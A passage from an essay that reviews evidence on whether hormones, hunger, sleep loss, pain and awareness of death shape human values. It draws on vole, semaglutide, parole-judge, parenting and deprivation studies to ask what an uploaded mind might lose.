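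Later work found that losing the oxytocin receptor does change some of the voles' behaviour. According to the published reviews of *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, by Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025), voles without the receptor show a weaker preference for their partners when they have spent less time together. Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens of 37 voles. At first meeting, females without the receptor spent less time than normal females in contact with a new male, and their brains responded less when they sniffed him. Males without it were friendlier than normal males towards a new female. Once the females had bonded, their behaviour towards their partners, and their brain activity during it, were close to normal.

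Losing the oxytocin receptor harms prairie voles' friendships more than their bonds with mates. *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships* (2025) examined these friendships, which voles form with companions of the same sex. The Transmitter reported that females without the receptor struggled to make friends, were no more motivated to be with a friend than with a stranger, and soon lost track of their friends in a group. Annaliese Beery, who led the work, thinks oxytocin matters more for particular relationships than for sociability in general. This is relevant to values because loving someone means caring about that person in particular, and a vole that is equally happy with any companion has lost something like that. But voles without the receptor still bond with mates, so even this kind of preference does not always need it.

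A little arithmetic shows how backup routes can mislead. Suppose that a bond can form through any of k independent routes, and that each works with probability p:

chance of bonding = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each of three routes independently has an 80% chance of producing a bond, voles with all three bond 99% of the time. Voles with two routes bond 96% of the time, and an experimenter would need hundreds of animals to notice the difference. Voles with one route still bond 80% of the time, and voles with none never bond. Someone who removed one hormone at a time, restoring each before removing the next, would conclude that none of them mattered, even though removing all of them would prevent bonding.

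The timing of the loss may also matter. Voles bred without the oxytocin receptor had their whole lives to develop a substitute, but an adult vole given a blocking drug has no substitute. If an adult's upload lost its oxytocin signals, it would be more like the vole given the drug.

### Drugs that imitate a gut hormone

After a meal, the intestine releases the hormone GLP-1, which helps control blood sugar and makes people feel full. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, acts on the same receptors for much longer. Some patients who took it for diabetes or obesity said they had also lost interest in alcohol, which led researchers to test it as a treatment for drinking.

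*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial so far, of 108 people in Copenhagen who were obese and wanted help with their drinking. All could have up to ten sessions of therapy, and half received weekly semaglutide for 26 weeks while the other half received placebo. At the start they drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. That fell by about 12 days with semaglutide and 8 with placebo, a difference of about 4 after adjusting for how much they drank at the start. Craving also fell more with semaglutide, and a blood marker of drinking fell only with semaglutide.

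Many patients could probably guess which treatment they were getting, because 57% of those on semaglutide felt nauseous, compared with 7% of those on placebo. The patients who lost the most weight also tended to cut down most on heavy drinking, so the drug may have worked partly through fullness or nausea. It made no measurable difference to smoking, but only 31 of the patients smoked.

Other trials have had mixed results. In an earlier trial with 48 people who had not sought treatment, semaglutide reduced craving and the number of drinks on each drinking day, but not the number of drinking days. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* (Singh and Das, 2026) reports that in a third trial, semaglutide tablets reduced heavy drinking but not the main outcome, which was craving in response to cues in the laboratory. Exenatide, an older drug of the same type, did not reduce heavy drinking overall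 in a trial with 127 patients. *Efficacy and Safety of Glucagon‐Like Peptide‐1 Agonists for Psychiatric Symptoms* describes a study of 13 cocaine users in which a single dose of exenatide did not change how much cocaine they took.

Before their first injection, the Copenhagen patients already wanted to drink less. Semaglutide weakened a drive they did not endorse, which made it easier for them to live by the values they had.

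Singh and Das point out that nobody knows whether the benefit lasts after treatment stops. The answer would help decide between the two models of learned wants in the section on homeostasis. The craving should return soon if the hormone only acts as a multiplier, but slowly or not at all if six months of less rewarding drinks have led patients to unlearn it.

### Do these drugs reduce wanting in general?

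Some users say semaglutide and similar drugs have made them care less about everything. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that people lost pleasure, motivation, sexual desire and interest in their hobbies. The Daily Herald describes a 51-year-old mother who had loved sport since childhood but now found it, like everything else, "meh". Some users blame the drugs for falling out of love. If they are right, a hormone signal can weaken desires unrelated to food, which would be much more worrying for uploads than a loss of appetite.

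*An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health* describes a plausible mechanism. In rodents, activating GLP-1 receptors in the brain's reward system reduces the dopamine released in response to drugs such as cocaine and alcohol, but doesn't change the baseline level. This suggests that activating the receptors blunts peaks of reward rather than motivation in general.

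A case report, *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus*, comes closer to an experiment. The man became depressed when his dose rose from 3 to 7 mg. After he stopped and restarted the drug, he was well at 3 mg, but the symptoms returned as his dose approached 7 mg. His doctors caution that the two-week break was too short to clear the drug from his body. In contrast, *Resolution of anhedonia-like symptoms in patients treated for obesity with tirzepatide* describes three patients who regained their capacity for pleasure on a related drug.

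Larger studies have not found a general loss. The 48-person alcohol trial, *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, detected no effect on depression scores, and the patients in Copenhagen rated their psychological health slightly better on semaglutide than on placebo. epocrates' *GLP‑1 therapy may protect mental health in diabetes with depression or anxiety* (2026) summarises a Swedish study of 95,490 people with a history of depression or anxiety. Those on semaglutide had a 42% lower risk of their mental illness getting worse, though people who get the drug may differ in other ways. Robert Kaestner and Cuiping Schiman found no measurable shift in mood, employment or marriage among users, according to the University of Chicago's *GLP-1 drugs may hold few benefits beyond physical health, study finds*. If the injections were making many people fall out of love, the effect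 should show up in marriage data, although perhaps not for several years.

Two studies measured motivation directly. McDonald's *It can help weight loss and ward off disease* describes a 16-week trial in 72 overweight people with major depression. Participants chose repeatedly between an easy task with a small, certain reward and a harder one with a larger, uncertain reward. Those on semaglutide became more willing to make an effort, the opposite of what the anecdotes suggest, but the trial was mainly designed to test something else. *Computational phenotyping of effort-based decision-making in type-2 diabetes on and off semaglutide* found no difference in motivation between people with diabetes who took the drug and those who did not. Most likely, a minority of users do lose interest in things, but this doesn't show in the averages. A trial could check by asking every participant, before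 and during treatment, about the people and activities they love most.

### Parents, by birth and by adoption

Becoming a parent changes what people care about more than almost anything else in adult life. In pregnancy, progesterone and oestradiol rise to many times their usual levels, then fall sharply within days of the birth. Elseline Hoekzema and colleagues (2017) scanned 25 women before and after their first pregnancy. Grey matter had shrunk in regions that people use to understand others, and the change was still there two years later. Mothers with larger changes reported stronger attachment to their babies. Pregnancy may be an exception to the rule that hormones have only passing effects on adults.

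Fathers' hormones change as well. Lee Gettler and colleagues (2011) followed 624 young men in the Philippines for four and a half years. Among those who found a partner and became fathers, testosterone fell by 26% in the morning and 34% in the evening, much more than in single men without children. Fathers who spent three or more hours a day on childcare had the lowest levels. Later studies also found that fathers tend to have less testosterone than other men, though the average difference is small. In fatherhood, behavior seems to affect hormones at least as much as hormones affect behavior.

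Studies of adoptive parents suggest that people can come to care deeply about a baby without the hormones of pregnancy. Linda van den Dries and colleagues (2009) combined studies of adopted children and found that those adopted before their first birthday were as likely to be securely attached as children who stayed with their birth parents. This measures the child's attachment, not the parent's, but babies rarely become securely attached to adults who do not care about them. Eyal Abraham and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 89 new parents, including 48 gay fathers raising infants without a mother, while they watched videos of their babies. The amygdala, a region involved in emotional vigilance, was about as active in these gay fathers as in mothers who were the main carers, and more active than in fathers who mainly helped.

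People can come to love a child as their own without pregnancy, but they may still need hormones to do so. Johanna Bick and colleagues (2013) measured oxytocin in 41 foster mothers after they had cuddled their foster babies. In the first two months, mothers who produced more oxytocin responded more strongly to pictures of babies in general. Three months later, mothers who produced more oxytocin also responded more strongly to a picture of their own foster child. Adoption may lead to the same hormonal state as pregnancy by another route, just as the voles seem to form bonds by another route.

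### Why one hormone is a weak guide to all of them

Hormones most clearly affect desires for particular bodily satisfactions. Sexual desire usually falls when testosterone does, and GLP-1 drugs reduce hunger and probably the craving for alcohol. Hormones can also change mood, although less predictably. Generosity and trust barely change in the large trials, and nobody has reliably shown that changing a hormone makes adults stop loving their families or abandon their principles. This evidence fits the second view, in which an adult's values are held in the brain, better than a version of the first in which each value needs its own continuing hormonal support.

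But all these people still had dozens of other hormones. If several hormones can support the same motive, the evidence is compatible with almost any outcome for an upload with no hormones. The body also adjusts when one hormone changes (people eat more when leptin falls, for example), so researchers never see the effect of one change alone.

People whose pituitary gland has failed can lose many hormones at once. The pituitary controls the thyroid, the sex organs and the production of cortisol, a hormone that helps the body cope with stress. Without treatment, these patients often become exhausted and apathetic and lose their sexual desire, and a severe lack of cortisol can kill them. They still have other hormones, including insulin, leptin and ghrelin. Their apathy supports the idea that people need some hormones to act on what matters to them. It is weaker evidence that values themselves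 depend on hormones, because anyone that ill would struggle to do much, and patients generally recover their interest in life when doctors replace the missing hormones.

Many patients take the same dose of thyroid hormone every day for decades and still care about their work and their children. This is some evidence that an uploaded mind could keep its values even if its body signals were held constant. Hormones that normally change in response to meals, danger or the company of others may be harder to replace with a fixed level.

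## What hunger, tiredness, pain and reminders of death do to moral choice

Michael Bess listed hunger and pain among the things a machine would need before anyone could recognise it as human. But in a survey of 197 people reported in *Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* (Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues, 2019), 79% said that hungry people are more selfish. If they are right, and if tiredness and pain do similar harm, an upload or enhanced person without these states might live up to its values better than the rest of us.

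Researchers can test how bodily states and thoughts of death affect moral choice more easily than they can test most claims about uploads. They can make volunteers hungry, tired or less sensitive to pain for a few hours, or remind them that they will die, and then see how they treat other people.

### Judges before and after lunch

The most famous evidence comes from two Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after the break.

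Critics doubted that food could make so much difference. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people who worked with the boards and learned that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session. These prisoners were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they allowed for this.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, offered a subtler explanation. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will mostly hear cases that end in refusal. In his simulation, with five minutes left, the judge would start only 12% of the cases that deserved a favourable ruling, but 46% of the others. About 36% of all requests succeeded, so the success rate among the cases started at that point would be

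(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

even though the judge treated every prisoner fairly. Glöckner's simulated judge produced a curve much like the real one. But this judge could guess how long the next case would take, and Danziger and colleagues say the real judges knew nothing about a case until the prisoner appeared. When Glöckner removed the foresight, the drop shrank to roughly 15%.

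Two of the original researchers have since studied new records from the same setting. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 rulings and found that the success rate fell from 60% to around 30% over a session. It also checked whether the decline was due to lawyers or to judges aiming for a fixed session length, and neither seemed to explain it. There is probably a real effect, but it is less than half as large as the one in the original study.

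The effect of a break on a judge's decisions may have little to do with hunger, because a break also gives the judge some rest. In the 2011 data, the number of cases since the last break predicted refusals better than the time since the break. Hunger depends on time, so this suggests that the strain of making decisions was the cause, but the two measures rose together too closely to be sure.

*Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) examined about half a million criminal cases and found that Muslim judges acquitted more defendants during Ramadan. This is the opposite of what we would expect if hunger made judges harsh. Higher courts also reversed fewer of their Ramadan decisions. According to The Vibes' *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient*, acquittals rose by around 40%, and by 10% for each extra hour of fasting, while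 non-Muslim judges showed no such increase. In *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023), a report on the science news site Phys.org, Mehmood suggests that the ritual's idea of clemency may be responsible.

The effect of hunger therefore seems to depend on what a person takes it to mean. A woman keeping a religious fast may be short with her brother in the afternoon and still give more to a beggar that evening. An uploaded mind that never got hungry could still think about clemency during the holy month. But judges were more lenient when the fast was longer, so feeling the hunger may be part of how the ritual works. If so, the uploaded mind would lose that part.

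### Generosity on an empty stomach

Experiments on hunger and generosity avoid some of the problems with court records. Häusser and colleagues ran four studies with 795 people in Germany. In two of them, everyone fasted from ten the evening before, and half of them, chosen at random, then had something sweet to eat before playing games for real money. In another, the team approached people outside a cafeteria just before or just after lunch. These are some of the results:

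| Choice | Hungry | Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Put into a shared pot, out of €8 | €4.52 | €3.74 |
| Put into a shared pot, out of €10 | €5.73 | €6.04 |
| Offered in the ultimatum game, out of €10 | €4.49 | €4.76 |
| Given to a stranger, out of €6 | €2.60 | €2.67 |
| Packs of nuts given to a stranger, out of 10 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Willing to volunteer for an unpaid study | 45% | 47% |

None of these differences was large enough to rule out chance. When the team pooled the tasks in which the other person could not respond, hunger reduced generosity by about a tenth of a standard deviation. For the gift out of €6, that would mean giving around 14 cents less.

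Other experiments have had mixed results. In *‘Sharing in need’* (2021), van Dillen, Lelieveld and colleagues gave students Oreo cookies to divide with a stranger. Students who had fasted overnight kept more, but students also gave more away when they knew the stranger had fasted. In *Hunger Affects Social Decisions in a Multi-Round Public Goods Game* (2020), Fraser and Nettle had 264 people play twenty rounds in groups of four. Those who had skipped breakfast were more generous in the first round and punished their partners less. Fraser and Nettle had not registered their predictions in advance, and with so many possible outcomes, some differences would appear by chance.

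Fraser and Nettle cite accounts of some famines in which people stole from one another and others in which they shared. In 1944 and 1945 the physiologist Ancel Keys put 36 American conscientious objectors on roughly half rations for 24 weeks. They lost about a quarter of their weight, thought constantly about food, and became irritable and withdrawn. Yet most kept to the diet, although they could have bought food in town, because they had volunteered to help starving people in Europe.

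People would probably be about as generous if they never felt hungry. The most likely loss would be in practices that use hunger for a purpose, such as fasts and hunger strikes.

### Tired people help less

Lost sleep has a clearer effect. In *Sleep loss leads to the withdrawal of human helping*, Ben Simon, Vallat and colleagues (2022) asked 24 young adults, after a normal night and after a night awake, how likely they would be to help in everyday situations, such as a stranger struggling with grocery bags. The average answer fell from 3.88 to 3.59 on a five-point scale after the night awake, and the drop was no smaller for friends and colleagues than for strangers. In a second study, 136 people kept diaries for four days and were less willing to help after a night of broken sleep, though the number of hours they slept made no difference.

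People don't always help when they say they would, so the team also looked at more than three million donations to an American charity website. Donations were about 10% smaller in the week after the clocks went forward, when people lose an hour's sleep. They did not drop in Arizona and Hawaii, which do not change their clocks. But nobody knows how well the donors slept, and that week might differ from other weeks in ways besides sleep.

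Later work mostly agrees. *Restless nights, cold hearts* (Gordon-Hecker, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 347 people, in which one group had to wake briefly five times during the night. In the morning, this group showed less empathy and made fewer choices that favoured others. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2022 study, but Dickinson and Todd McElroy independently found that 184 young adults became less generous and less trusting when they slept too little. However, *Gender Differences in Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risk and Inequality Aversion* reports that sleep loss made only women more selfish, and in *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, a nap did not change what 60 students would do in moral dilemmas.

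By the test in the first section, sleep loss changes people's drives or mood. Ben Simon and colleagues report that the wish to help returned after sleep, and few people who snapped at a colleague after a bad night would defend it the next day. An upload that never got sleepy would probably be slightly kinder.

### Does willpower run out?

For many years psychologists thought that mental effort had a similar effect. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that people who had resisted chocolates gave up sooner on an impossible puzzle. They proposed that all self-control draws on one limited supply, and called using it up "ego depletion". If they were right, people would behave worse after any demanding task.

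Ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it afterwards, has not survived large replications. Glöckner cites one by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants that found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily have been zero. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs, who had long supported the theory, led another with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants, which found an effect of 0.06. *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion* (Zha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did find that four- and five-year-olds helped less after a depleting task, but given the earlier failures to replicate, another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. Doing a mental task while deciding also seems to matter little. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, people who did so chose to give money away in 61.5% of decisions, against 63.1% for everyone else.

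These tasks last minutes, but Antonius Wiehler and colleagues (2022) had 40 people work for more than six hours. One group did hard versions of memory and sorting tasks, and the other did easy versions. Between tasks, everyone chose among rewards that differed in size, delay and effort. By the end of the day, the group doing the hard versions had become more inclined to take smaller rewards that came soon or needed little effort. Glutamate had also built up in their lateral prefrontal cortex, a region that supports self-control. Neurons use glutamate to signal, but it can do harm if it accumulates.

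The same laboratory had reported a similar shift in choices in 2016, but the groups in the 2022 study were small and other teams need to repeat the work. In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015) found that people's choices about risk became less stable after 60 to 90 minutes of taxing work. All of these choices concerned money for the person choosing, and it is still unclear whether a hard day makes anyone less honest.

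### What an agent that never tires would lack

Wiehler's team suggests that fatigue makes people stop before glutamate builds up too far. Robert Kurzban and colleagues (2013) proposed instead that the unpleasant feeling of effort is an estimate of what else the mind could be doing. The psychologist Robert Hockey similarly argued that fatigue interrupts a person's current goal so that they reconsider neglected ones.

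A small model shows why this could matter for values. Suppose that Ana goes on working as long as

W − F × t > A

where W is the value to her of another hour's work, F is how fast fatigue builds up, t is the number of hours she has already worked, and A is the value of the best alternative, which is visiting Ben. If W is 10, F is 1 and A is 6, she leaves to see Ben after four hours. If an upload of Ana never tires, F is zero and she never leaves, although she cares about Ben exactly as much as before. Her work happens to be worth slightly more to her than a visit at every moment, so the visit never comes.

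She could solve this by noticing that the hundredth hour of work achieves less than the first, or that Ben gets lonelier the longer she stays away. She could also schedule time with him, as people schedule dentist appointments because no feeling reminds them in time. But she would have to see the problem first, and anyone who employed her would have little reason to point it out.

If fatigue comes from glutamate building up, an uploaded mind would tire only if engineers simulated that chemistry, but if fatigue is an estimate the brain makes, a good copy should include it. In *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, Soutschek and Tobler (2020) disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex with brain stimulation from outside the skull. This made people less willing to take on hard mental tasks, but the work they had already done tired them less. Fatigue therefore seems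 to depend partly on how the brain registers past effort. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* gives the chemical account some support by linking levels of glutamate, lactate and aspartate to people's willingness to make an effort, but it compares different people rather than following anyone through a long day.

Losing mental fatigue would therefore be more likely to change Ana's priorities than to remove one of her values. A single goal, possibly a good one, could crowd out the rest.

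### Compassion in people who have never felt pain

A few people have never felt pain, so pain can be used to test Byrnes's account of sympathy in a way the other states can't. If he is right, these people should have trouble sympathizing with other people's pain, because they have none of their own to learn from.

In 2006, the French neurologist Nicolas Danziger tested 12 people born unable to feel pain. They judged pain from faces as well as healthy people did, and on average they gave normal ratings of how painful various injuries would be. But when they watched videos of accidents in which the victim's face and voice showed no sign of pain, they rated the injuries as less painful than healthy people did and found the videos less unpleasant. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings. This was not true of the healthy group, who could presumably rely on their own memories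 of being hurt.

He later scanned the brains of patients like these while they looked at other people in pain. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, reports that the insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which are active when people feel pain themselves, responded in the patients much as they did in others. The patients with the most empathy also had the most activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* notes that the patients used extra prefrontal areas, perhaps because they had to work out what someone else was feeling. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* reports that images of bodily damage still distress people with this condition.

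So people can care about a kind of suffering they have never felt. They may miss it when the victim doesn't show it, and are more likely to notice it if they are kind enough to make the effort. This partly supports Byrnes. But these patients have known fear, grief and embarrassment, which help them recognise distress. An upload that had never felt bad in any way would find this much harder.

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, needed almost no painkillers after an operation on her hand at 66. Her doctors noticed, and Abdella Habib and colleagues (2019) investigated her case. All her life she had burnt and cut herself without noticing at once, and sometimes she realised that her skin was burning only when she smelled it. She also got the lowest possible score on an anxiety questionnaire. The researchers traced her insensitivity to pain and her low anxiety to a missing piece of DNA near the gene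 for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She also had a common variant that weakens the enzyme.

Cameron worked as a teacher and brought up children, and Habib's team described forgetfulness as her main difficulty apart from her injuries. Nobody tested her compassion, and one person can't show what would happen to everyone else. Still, if caring about other people required pain and anxiety, she should have been visibly cold, and nobody who studied her reported that.

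### Painkillers and other people's pain

Millions of people take painkillers every day to reduce their own pain. In 2016 Dominik Mischkowski, Jennifer Crocker and Baldwin Way gave students 1,000 mg of paracetamol or a placebo in two experiments, with 80 and 114 participants. Students who took paracetamol rated other people's pain as less severe and felt less distress about it. The effects were modest, and all the data came from one laboratory.

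Placebo painkillers allow a cleaner test because they reduce pain without a drug. Markus Rütgen and colleagues (2015) found that people who believed they had taken a strong painkiller also felt less empathy for someone receiving electric shocks. In a related experiment, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids removed the effect. A hypnosis study found that pain relief by hypnosis also reduced brain responses to others' pain.

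These findings don't always hold. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* reports a preregistered experiment in which a fake painkilling gel made one hand of 45 people less sensitive. They felt no less empathy for strangers with an injury to that hand than for strangers with an injury to the other. Because the gel affected only one hand, the result is mainly evidence against the idea that people feel another's pain in the matching part of their own body. Helena Hartmann and colleagues (2022) then gave 90 people the chance to spare someone pain by squeezing a handle. Those on a placebo painkiller squeezed less hard and helped less often when the help would make only a small difference. But they did not report significantly less empathy, so the study failed to replicate the earlier finding that placebo painkillers reduce empathy.

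Pain can also interfere with empathy. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* cites studies in which people with chronic pain had less activity in brain networks involved in empathy. People in pain may have little attention left for the pain of others.

On this evidence, an upload that lost the ability to feel pain as an adult would still care about others, but it might underestimate how much some injuries hurt. It could correct for that by asking people. Its care for its own body would change more, because people learn that care largely from being hurt, though an upload that could not be damaged would hardly need to take such care.

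### Reminders of death

Terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s from the work of Ernest Becker, makes fear of death central to moral life:

1. People want to live and know that they will die, which would terrify them if they thought about it often.
2. A culture protects them by offering a way to be part of something that lasts, such as a nation, a faith or a family line.
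3. The protection works only while they believe in the culture and think they meet its standards.
4. Therefore, when something reminds people of death, they should defend their culture's values more strongly and judge those who break them more harshly.

If the theory is right, people who could not die would hold their moral codes less firmly. They might be less devoted, but also less hostile to foreigners and heretics.

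The first well-known experiment on reminders of death also involved judges. In 1989 Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues asked 22 municipal judges in Arizona to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Those who had just written about their own death set it at $455 on average, and the others at $50. In 2010 Brian Burke and colleagues reviewed 277 experiments on reminders of death and found a moderate effect on average. But journals are more likely to publish positive results, so an average of published studies may overstate the effect.

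In Many Labs 4, Richard Klein and colleagues tried to repeat one of the classic experiments on reminders of death. Americans wrote about either their own death or another topic, then rated the writers of two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. Some laboratories followed a protocol that the original researchers had advised on, and others designed their own. In the published version, with 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants, thinking about death did not make people favour the patriotic writer under either kind of protocol.

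Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, who support the theory, objected that several laboratories had tested fewer than the 40 people per condition that the project's plan required. When they left those laboratories out, they found some support for the effect. Julia Haaf and colleagues then repeated the analysis under many rules for whom to include, and most of the results counted against the effect. I find the approach of Haaf and colleagues more convincing, because an effect that appears only under certain rules for choosing data is unlikely to be a major force in people's lives.

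However, a writing exercise is a weak test of the idea behind the theory, because everyone in the control group also knew that they would die. If the reminder has no effect, this shows that thinking about death for a few more minutes changes little, but never having had to think about it at all could have a quite different effect.

### When the future gets shorter

According to the Stanford psychologist Laura Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory, people who think they have a lot of time left want to learn things and meet people who may be useful or interesting later, while people who think they have little time left prefer company that means something to them now.

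In the standard test, Carstensen and her colleagues ask people to imagine having half an hour free and to choose whether to spend it with a close relative, the author of a book they have just read, or a new acquaintance they seem to have much in common with. Older people usually choose the relative, and younger people spread their choices more evenly. When younger people imagine that they are about to move across the country alone, they choose the relative too. Helene Fung, Carstensen and Amy Lutz (1999) asked older people to imagine that a new medical treatment would give them 20 more years of healthy life, and the older people's preference for the relative disappeared.

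This experiment came closer than any other to testing what an enhanced person would want. Its scenario was hypothetical, and people who imagine a phone call from their doctor may not behave like people who receive one. But the pattern also appears outside the laboratory. Carstensen and Barbara Fredrickson found that men with symptoms of HIV, at a time when the illness was usually fatal, thought about possible companions much as elderly people did, although they were far younger. In Hong Kong, younger people's preferences moved towards those of older people as the 1997 return to China approached, and moved back afterwards.

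The shift looks like a change of priority, since young people who would rather meet the author still love their mothers. But it matters because how people spend their time determines which of their relationships last. An upload with the same small risk of deletion every year would always expect to live thousands more years. If Carstensen is right, it would still choose the author over its mother at an age when people today choose their mothers. Carstensen's work is the best empirical support so far for Scheffler's argument that limited time makes people set priorities, but it supports a weaker conclusion than his, because people with decades ahead of them still value things.

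### From one morning to a whole life

Nearly all of these experiments compare people who are hungry, tired or frightened with people who are not but soon will be again. A student who has just eaten pudding has been hungry thousands of times and expects to be hungry by evening. Her generosity may depend on knowing what hunger is like, and eating doesn't remove that knowledge. A brief change can also exaggerate the effect of a permanent loss, because people whose loss is permanent find other ways to manage, as some of Danziger's patients did.

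Lasting conditions are more informative, but they are rare and hard to interpret. People with Prader–Willi syndrome, which usually results from missing or inactive genes on chromosome 15, never feel properly full. In some ways they resemble an uploaded mind whose energy signal is stuck at hungry. Many of them steal food and have violent tempers, and their families often lock the kitchen. They can also be affectionate and attached to the people around them, which suggests that constant hunger does not stop people from loving. But the syndrome also causes intellectual disability and affects several hormones, so nobody can say how much of the behaviour comes from hunger.

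Semaglutide and similar drugs have kept millions of people from feeling very hungry, some of them for years. Researchers could ask people before they start the drugs, and again several years later, how much they give to food banks and how bad they think it is to go without dinner. If the answers stayed the same, it would be much safer to assume that an upload could never feel hungry and still care about starving people.

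## Does care for others survive when a person no longer needs them?

An enhanced person who never got hungry and needed nobody's help might still get lonely. She would seek people out if company is a need of its own, but she would have no reason to if people want company only for the food, safety and nursing it brings. It is harder to say whether she would care about the people she found, because a person can seek company to relieve her own loneliness without caring how the others fare.

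### Company as a need like food

In *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2023) separated female mice from their cage mates for up to five days. In most strains, the longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent sniffing, grooming and crawling under its companion when they met again. This extra contact declined over the reunion, much as eating slows during a meal.

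The team found neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus, that became active when a mouse was alone and stopped firing when another mouse joined it. Using light to switch these isolation neurons on made mice that already had company seek more of it. Mice also avoided the chamber where the light came on, so the activity is presumably unpleasant. Switching the neurons off made isolated mice less eager for contact. Other neurons nearby became active on reunion and seem to inhibit the isolation neurons. In The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, Catherine Dulac, who led the work, compares the two groups to the opposing sets of neurons that control hunger.

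Mice need to touch their companions. Harvard Gazette's *Food, water — and a friendly face* describes an experiment in which mice could see, hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider, but still behaved much like mice that had been alone. After isolation, mice also preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to one of bare plastic. *Nature* published the final version of the study in 2025.

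In other ways the need for company is unlike hunger. Two of the six mouse strains hardly seemed to miss company. Mice that spend more than four weeks alone begin to dislike company, whereas starving mice do not begin to dislike food. Isolated mice also showed no preference between a familiar mouse and a stranger, so they seemed to want company in general. Ana cares about Ben in particular, so her care must involve more than this circuit.

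In people, Tomova and her colleagues (2020) compared ten hours without any social contact, including social media and fiction, with ten hours without food. Of the 40 volunteers, 36 felt lonelier after the isolation. Craving for company then averaged 66 out of 100, while craving for food after the fast averaged 80. In brain scans after isolation, pictures of people enjoying themselves together produced a stronger response in the parts of each volunteer's midbrain that reacted most to reward and novelty. But the difference disappeared when the team defined the region by anatomy. Compared with an ordinary day, isolation mainly weakened the response to pictures of food, and fasting the response to pictures of people together.

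Food still seems to be the stronger need over a single day. Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, found that eight hours without food or without company left 30 women about equally tired, but going without food raised the desire for food about twice as much as isolation raised the desire for company. During a COVID-19 lockdown, people who lived alone or were very sociable also felt drained on days without contact.

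Long-term loneliness may have the opposite effect. *The neuroscience of unmet social needs* (Tomova, Tye and Saxe, 2019) reports that chronically lonely people are usually less motivated to seek company, which resembles what happened to the mice after four weeks. An enhanced person with an unaltered hypothalamus would probably want company at first, but might stop wanting it after years alone. She could also satisfy the need with other enhanced people, so the need would give her little reason to be kind to anyone else.

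### Children who had food but little comfort

Children want company from very early on, but attachment to particular people has to develop. The best evidence on what this requires comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001 in Romanian institutions where a few staff looked after many children. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers drew names from a hat to decide which of 136 children, aged 22 months on average, would go to trained foster families. The others stayed in institutional care, although many later moved to families too.

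Anna Smyke and colleagues (2010) tested attachment when the children were three and a half. About 49% of the foster group were securely attached to their carer, compared with 18% of the institutional group and 65% of children who had always lived with their own families. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* reports that children whom early deprivation had left withdrawn improved after placement, but those it had left indiscriminately friendly, who might walk off with a stranger, improved more slowly.

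By age 12, children in the trial's institutional group were 7.2 times as likely to score above the cut-off on a callousness questionnaire, according to *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly on the whole scale, so the result may depend on where the researchers put the cut-off. In boys, the benefit of foster care seemed to come from how carers had responded to their distress when they were small, rather than from the carers' general warmth. Hedrih (2026), in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, reports that the foster group was still coping better with everyday life 16 years on, and that the quality of care helped to explain the difference.

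The institutions fed the children, so food alone does not produce normal attachment. Similarly, in the 1950s the psychologist Harry Harlow found that infant monkeys clung to a cloth-covered model of a mother even when a bare wire one held the milk.

These findings support acquiring dependence, except that people need other people, as well as a body, to form some of their values. An adult who was uploaded or enhanced would already have been through this stage, but her children might not go through it. If someone engineered a baby that never felt distress, its parents would have no distress to respond to, and responses to distress seemed to be what mattered for the Bucharest boys.

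### A motive that need may have created

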